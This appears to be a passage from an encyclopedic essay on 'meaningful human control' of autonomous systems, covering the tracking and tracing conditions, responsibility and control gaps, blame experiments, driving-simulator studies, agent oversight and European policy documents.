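Neither version of the condition specifies how much a person has to know. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that the person must understand how the software reaches its decisions, a requirement that would rule out much of modern machine learning. They call a system explainable if its users can study and understand how it turns inputs into outputs, and argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps.

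Being able to explain a system's behaviour is not sufficient for tracing, because the explanation may come too late or reach the wrong people. After months of study, a few specialists might work out why a complex system failed, although nobody who designed, used or regulated it could have predicted the failure. Explaining the algorithm also does not help if the confusion comes from the organisation, where responsibility is spread across many people and departments.

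A person can be culpable for using a machine they know they cannot predict. If a properly trained commander knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission and it unlawfully kills civilians, the commander cannot plead ignorance of how the software works. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say the same of a car company manager, or the head of a road safety agency, who allows a vehicle onto public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the developers, who have less say in such decisions.

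On this view, knowing a system's limits can be enough for tracing. This is plausible for blame, but tracing achieves little without tracking. The commander is like someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and is responsible for the result despite having hardly controlled it.

Other kinds of responsibility require a better understanding of the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss a doctor who uses an AI system for diagnosis and has to explain the result to a patient. The doctor can't do this just by knowing that the system is sometimes wrong. They say the doctor must remain able to understand how the system functions, which is difficult if even its designers cannot say how it tells a positive case from a negative one. They claim only that some responsibility gaps can be closed without explainable algorithms, and this gap may not be one of them.

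### Four gaps

The doctor's difficulty is one of four kinds of responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. They think earlier writers, such as Matthias, focused too much on blame.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame for a harm | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
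| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's decisions to other people | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An explanation from officials to citizens | A private contractor that cannot or will not say why its software made mistakes with welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | A technology manager who sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is not part of the job |

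Large bureaucracies produced similar gaps long before learning machines did, and AI adds more people to the chain as well as software that is hard to understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a gap in culpability is harmful because people have less incentive to be careful if they can expect a valid excuse, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

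Tracing is supposed to help with all four gaps by ensuring that people have the abilities their roles require. For example, if a public body must answer to citizens, its own officials need to understand its software well enough to explain what the software does, and cannot leave the explanation to a contractor.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think a gap in culpability can be acceptable. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree, but reply that nobody has yet settled what precautions are reasonable for AI, and they do not want to leave that decision to engineers alone.

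### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and argue that there are no responsibility gaps at all. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, restate the argument step by step:

1. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human for it.
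2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
3. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.
4. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, and a responsibility gap is a contradiction.

They also explain why the idea seems convincing. Sometimes people wrongly assume that a terrible outcome must be somebody's fault. If a sober and careful driver has an accident because of the sun in their eyes, nobody is to blame. In other cases people stop looking for someone to blame too early. Nobody was driving the self-driving car, but if its engineers were negligent, they are indirectly to blame for the crash, just as a person who sabotages a car would be.

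Comparisons with humans can also mislead. Sparrow observed that a human who did what a killer robot might do would immediately face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that a machine that cannot understand moral reasons is more like a young child, whom we do not blame.

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the definition in step 1. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "culpability gap" differently, to mean a harm for which everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, and that idea is not contradictory. Their other three gaps are not about blame, so the argument does not apply to them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that other definitions of a responsibility gap can be useful. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes splitting the concept into two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

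Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real danger is what they call a control gap. An agent has one when its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or, for a machine that is not a moral agent, should imitate. In practice, such an agent exposes others to a morally unacceptable level of risk. The drunk driver has a control gap from the moment they set off, whether or not they hit anyone. The people who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare this duty to the one van den Hoven described in 1998, which also underlies the example of the pilot.

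They list meaningful human control as one of four ways to close a control gap. The others are making the machine a genuine moral agent, adding safety barriers, and restricting where and how people may use it, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. They therefore keep the tracking and tracing conditions but use them to reduce risk. This approach fits the case of the weapon whose programmers and commanders each know only half of what they should, because that weapon is too dangerous to use no matter who is to blame.

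Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account may reopen the responsibility gap. They say that when a machine has a control gap, its makers or regulators must have failed in their duty and are, in principle, to blame. But makers and regulators can have excuses. A hundred people might each make a small, forgivable mistake and together produce a machine that is far too dangerous. This is very close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a culpability gap.

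### Are the two conditions enough?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking and tracing necessary conditions for meaningful human control, so a system that fails either one is not under such control. A system that satisfies both could still lack something else that such control requires.

In their examples, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sometimes treat the two conditions as sufficient as well as necessary. They infer, for instance, that the unlawful commander's weapon may be under meaningful human control because it satisfies both. Later authors suggest the same without quite saying so. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that both conditions "have to be satisfied", but they also present designing for them as a way to address all four gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe meaningful human control in terms of tracking and tracing and say that it can close a control gap.

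The two 2018 conditions are probably not enough. Suppose a weapon tracks the relevant reasons reliably enough to meet the tracking condition, and the only person who understands both its remaining faults and their own responsibility for them is a tester who cannot stop its release. Both conditions hold, but if one of those faults kills someone, it would still be unfair to blame the tester. The capacity that the 2021 version adds would deal with this case.

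### Whom people actually blame

Researchers have begun to test whether the conditions affect ordinary people's judgements. *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a talk at ESPP (2026), the annual meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes two online experiments. The abstract is anonymised for review. Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, announced a March 2026 lecture at which Markus Kneer would present new data on the same kinds of control, but the notice does not mention these experiments.

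Participants read about a hospital where an AI system called Astra sorted incoming patients by urgency. It misclassified a patient, who died a preventable death. Participants then rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

The first experiment had 260 participants and varied only the nurse's place in the process. The nurse either had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no role once the system was running. Ratings of the humans were very similar in the first two versions. Removing the nurse from the process changed ratings of the nurse by more than 1.39 standard deviations and those of the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73. Ratings of Astra stayed about the same throughout.

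The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system satisfied the tracking and tracing conditions. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when the system violated the conditions, but there was no detectable difference in the blame for Astra or the nurse. The paper calls the effect on the IT staff and the board "pronounced", but it was fairly small. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.021 for the IT staff and 0.034 for the board, or about 2 and 3 per cent.

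The system either satisfied both the tracking and tracing conditions or violated both, so the experiment cannot show whether tracing, tracking or both produced the effect.

Participants responded to the violations by blaming the people higher up, much as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp recommend, rather than concluding that nobody was left to blame. This does not show that those people deserved the blame. The public can be wrong about blame, which is why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about scapegoats. They hope that tracing will protect operators from unfair blame, but in this experiment the nurse received about as much blame whether or not the system satisfied the conditions.

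## How engineers and policy bodies have used the account

### From weapons to cars

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven end their 2018 paper by discussing self-driving cars. They argue that road accidents, medical treatment and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations, so human control matters in those areas too. Santoni de Sio wrote a white paper on self-driving cars for the Dutch infrastructure ministry in 2016, and the 2018 paper's advice to designers draws on it.

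That advice covers the vehicle, the road, and the training and institutions around them. Designers must first decide whose reasons the vehicle must respond to in traffic, and how reliably. Where the vehicle can't respond reliably enough, planners can change the road, as with the separate lane for cyclists.

The tracing condition has implications for training. For a car with assisted cruise control, engineers can work out which tasks the computer and the driver would each do best, but they also need to know whether real drivers are able and motivated to do their share. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that finding this out requires social and psychological research, and that new forms of training and licensing may have to make up for what drivers lack. New liability rules alone would not be enough, because drivers also need to understand how the system works and what they are responsible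 for.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their account as a starting point. They tell engineers what to find out, but not how to measure it or how much responsiveness is enough.

### Four properties for designers

A group at TU Delft tried to make the tracking and tracing conditions more usable. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties that a system of people and AI should have. The group included engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, with van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp among them. They brainstormed ways to satisfy the two conditions and sorted the ideas into themes, rather than deducing the properties from the conditions.

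They illustrate the properties with a car that drives itself under supervision and with hiring software. The software scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice, and the employer sets a pass mark. Neither the employer nor the candidate learns how the software reached a score.

| Property | In the car | In hiring |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral operational design domain, which the AI stays within | Safety, travel time and independence for older people all count | Less discrimination counts, and so does candidates' say in how they present themselves |
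| Compatible representations of the system and its setting | The driver and the software must agree on which of them is in control | Employer, candidates and software need the same idea of competence |
| Enough ability and authority for people to act on their responsibility | A driver who has lost track of the road cannot make good use of the right to take over | A manager who just signs off the scores has authority but does not really assess anyone |
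| Explicit links between the AI's actions and people aware of their responsibility | After stopping at an accident, the car reminds the driver of the duty to help | Explanations tie each score to what the job requires |

The first property builds on the car industry's term "operational design domain", the set of conditions a vehicle is built to work in, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expand the term to include what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but it ought to be used on nails. Engineers know how to enforce physical limits, for instance with geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and they are difficult to quantify. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people to decide when a system may leave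 its domain, and whether to use AI in a given setting at all.

The third property rests on a rule from research on human–machine systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. The tester who cannot stop a faulty weapon's release has responsibility without authority, which violates this principle.

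Under the fourth property, people who make morally important decisions about a system must be aware of their responsibility when they make them. Investigators must also be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it, so organisations have to log those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which has no explicit requirement to keep records.

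They call the properties necessary from a design perspective but not sufficient. In their view, each comes in degrees, and a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. This is sound design advice but doubtful as a claim about what control is. A small team might run a machine that they understand thoroughly and that responds well to their reasons, without ever having written down its moral domain. The best reason to write it down is that the 2018 account calls for tracking to be verifiable, and outsiders cannot check a system against limits that nobody has stated.

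### A test with drivers

Most work on the account has been conceptual. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues turned three of the four properties into questions for drivers and compared the drivers' answers with their driving.

They recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at TU Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and sat at a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane rural road, and the driver could only steer. In each trial of about 100 seconds, the car had to overtake nine slower vehicles by moving into the oncoming lane. In every automated trial, the automation failed without warning, following a pre-recorded path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver steered away. Participants knew the system might fail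 to detect things properly and that they had to step in.

The experiment compared two ways of sharing control of the steering wheel. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, and the driver feels the automation's push and corrects it. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation gave up control when the driver's torque passed 0.2 newton metres, and began to take over again once the driver had eased off for more than a second. Each participant drove one trial manually and then four in each mode, in random order.

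After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Three concerned compatible representations: whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood the car, and whether the two were working together. One was about sufficient control and one about feeling responsible. The last two covered safety and trust, which are not among the four properties. No statement covered the moral domain, because it was the same in both modes. George and colleagues also recorded reaction times, steering forces, the car's path and other measures of behaviour, and asked open questions at the end.

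The researchers had predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes and found four. Under shared control, drivers reacted faster, used a lower maximum force, took over more often and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist. The results for reactions and takeovers need some caution because the researchers detected these events differently in the two modes. Under shared control they looked for the moment when the driver and the automation began to push against each other, and under traded control for the moment when the driver gained authority.

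The predictions that linked behaviour to ratings did much worse. The data supported only one of the 15, that the more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). This result would remain significant under a strict correction for running 15 tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0033. Another relationship was significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported more control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014), although this result would not remain significant after the correction.

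In exploratory comparisons, drivers rated shared control higher for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. Their ratings for responsibility were fairly high and about equal in both modes. In the open answers, some drivers said that forces against their intention made them feel the car was taking control away. One driver felt more responsible because they did not trust the system.

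The questionnaire measures drivers' sense of control, which George and colleagues acknowledge does not show that the conditions for meaningful human control hold. In their experiment, the automation followed a fixed path and could not respond to drivers' intentions, yet some drivers felt understood when it happened to push the way they wanted to go. A manufacturer could produce that feeling by tuning the steering, without making the car any better at tracking reasons.

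The tracking condition applies to driver and car together. If the driver notices the motorcyclist and can easily steer away, the whole system has responded to a reason that the automation missed. On this view, the faster reactions under shared control are better evidence of tracking than the ratings are. But the study had only 24 young participants in a simulator, and George and colleagues offer the results as preliminary evidence for their method and do not generalise from them.

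Drivers' feelings have some bearing on tracing, because that condition partly requires a person to understand that others may blame them. The high ratings for responsibility suggest that telling drivers about their role can give them this understanding. The ratings don't measure whether those drivers could have prevented a crash, and George and colleagues worry that people may accept responsibility for failures they had little chance of correcting.

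### Agents that nobody can watch

Someone who lets an AI agent run their correspondence would lose the benefit of the agent if they had to approve dozens of messages an hour. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that the user set out rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect the logs and revise the instructions. They reserve real-time intervention for cases that the instructions flag. They interpret this approach as a way to make the agent track distal reasons, such as a research group's commitment to keep unpublished work confidential. A human secretary would pick up much of this from training and conversation, but the user has to spell it out for an agent. Baum and colleagues recognise that the approach can go wrong when people write the instructions, when the system translates or follows them, or when people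 inspect the results.

### Two European documents

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's paper has 208 citations in the Scopus database, according to TU Delft's research portal. The account's influence on policy is harder to establish than its academic influence, because many people use the phrase "meaningful human control" without having this theory in mind.

One early example is *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The group adopted it on 9 March 2018, nine days after the paper came out. The statement describes a broad consensus, in the debates on both weapons and vehicles, that meaningful human control is essential for moral responsibility. Its footnote credits the NGO Article 36 and does not mention the paper, and the statement does not set out tracking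 or tracing.

Van den Hoven was a member of the group and, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the statement's sole rapporteur. According to the statement, the principle means that people must keep ultimate control, and with it moral responsibility, instead of leaving either to "computers and their algorithms". The abstract of the 2018 paper uses almost the same words. But the group did not adopt the paper's answer to what meaningful human control is and how to bring it about. It wrote that attention now had to turn to those questions. The group also wanted users to be able to intervene in a system or shut it down when they think morality requires it. The 2018 account is more permissive, since it sometimes allows a system to go against its operator.

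The European Commission's expert group on driverless vehicles, whose rapporteur was Santoni de Sio, came much closer to the theory. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), made 20 recommendations to manufacturers, policy-makers and researchers. Recommendation 19, on culpability, nearly restates the tracing condition. Under it, organisations should ensure that the chain of design, development, control, regulation and use always includes "at least one human person (ideally more)" who has sufficient knowledge of the system and is sufficiently aware that others may blame them if something goes wrong.

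The recommendation improves on the 2018 wording by also requiring that the person have sufficient power. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that companies and regulators should not deploy technology that the people in their organisations lack the capacity to handle. They give the example of a car that hands over control a split second before a crash, and say that blaming its user would be scapegoating. They also recommend updating training and licensing so that users are "aware, able and motivated" to do their part, much as the 2018 paper had proposed.

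Tracking has no such obvious counterpart in the recommendations, whose three chapters cover road safety, data and algorithms, and responsibility. In *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, Santoni de Sio (2021) later regrouped the recommendations under eight themes, including meaningful human control. He cautioned that the whole expert group did not necessarily share this reading.

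Both documents are advisory, and neither states the Commission's official position. In each case, one of the paper's two authors was the rapporteur. The documents show that the ideas could be worded in a way that a mixed group of experts would sign, but they are weak evidence that policy-makers discovered the theory independently and found it useful.

### A ban that depends on an undefined term

Weapons negotiators especially need a definition of meaningful human control. The European Group on Ethics reported in 2018 that a majority of the states in the CCW, though not all, had endorsed a principle that weapons that "require no meaningful human control should be prohibited".

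The principle also fits the 2018 account awkwardly, because the principle treats control as something a weapon either requires or does not, so that states could ban one type and permit another. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, control belongs to the whole arrangement of weapon, commanders, training, rules and battlefield. A weapon could be under control when a well-trained crew uses it in an empty stretch of sea, but not when a crew that overestimates its abilities uses it in a city. A treaty based on their account would have to regulate where and how armed forces use a weapon and who must understand it, as well as what it can do. Such rules are harder to verify than a ban on a type of weapon, because an inspector cannot tell whether a commander understands a weapon by examining it.

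### Too many meanings for one theory?

Some critics doubt that any general theory of meaningful human control can be useful in practice. Kozlovski notes that the concept has remained vague and contested in law, citing Merel Ekelhof, Scott Robbins and Jovana Davidovic. Ekelhof argues that abstract concepts "are of little use if they ignore the operational context" in which people have to apply them.

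The demand for meaningful human control grew out of three objections to autonomous weapons, and an arrangement can meet one of them and fail another. A commander who fully understands a weapon and accepts the blame for it may close the responsibility gap, but this does not answer the objection that the machine's decision is an affront to human dignity. People also disagree about who should have control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) describes most accounts developed for weapons as sets of standards for a designated operator, such as a military commander. The 2018 account also includes designers, programmers and legislators.

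Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that their theory has one purpose. According to Veluwenkamp, the term "meaningful human control" is supposed to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. People with other aims can pursue them under other names. This reply keeps the theory coherent, but the theory then covers only part of what campaigners and diplomats have used the term to demand.

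Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can also say that they expected differences between contexts. Their 2018 paper calls meaningful human control "context- and norm-dependent" because it depends on whose reasons are relevant, which reasons those are, and how much responsiveness is sufficient. A hospital and an army can decide these matters differently and still use the same two conditions. This is a fair answer to the charge that the theory ignores context, especially since the paper discusses what a general would need to know before using an autonomous weapon.

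The account is less helpful to people who have to write rules, because they disagree about the details it leaves open. Two governments could both accept the tracking condition while one thinks a weapon need only follow its commander's lawful orders and the other thinks it must recognise a surrender by itself. Engineers have a similar complaint. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) finds that the concept still gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide in 2018.
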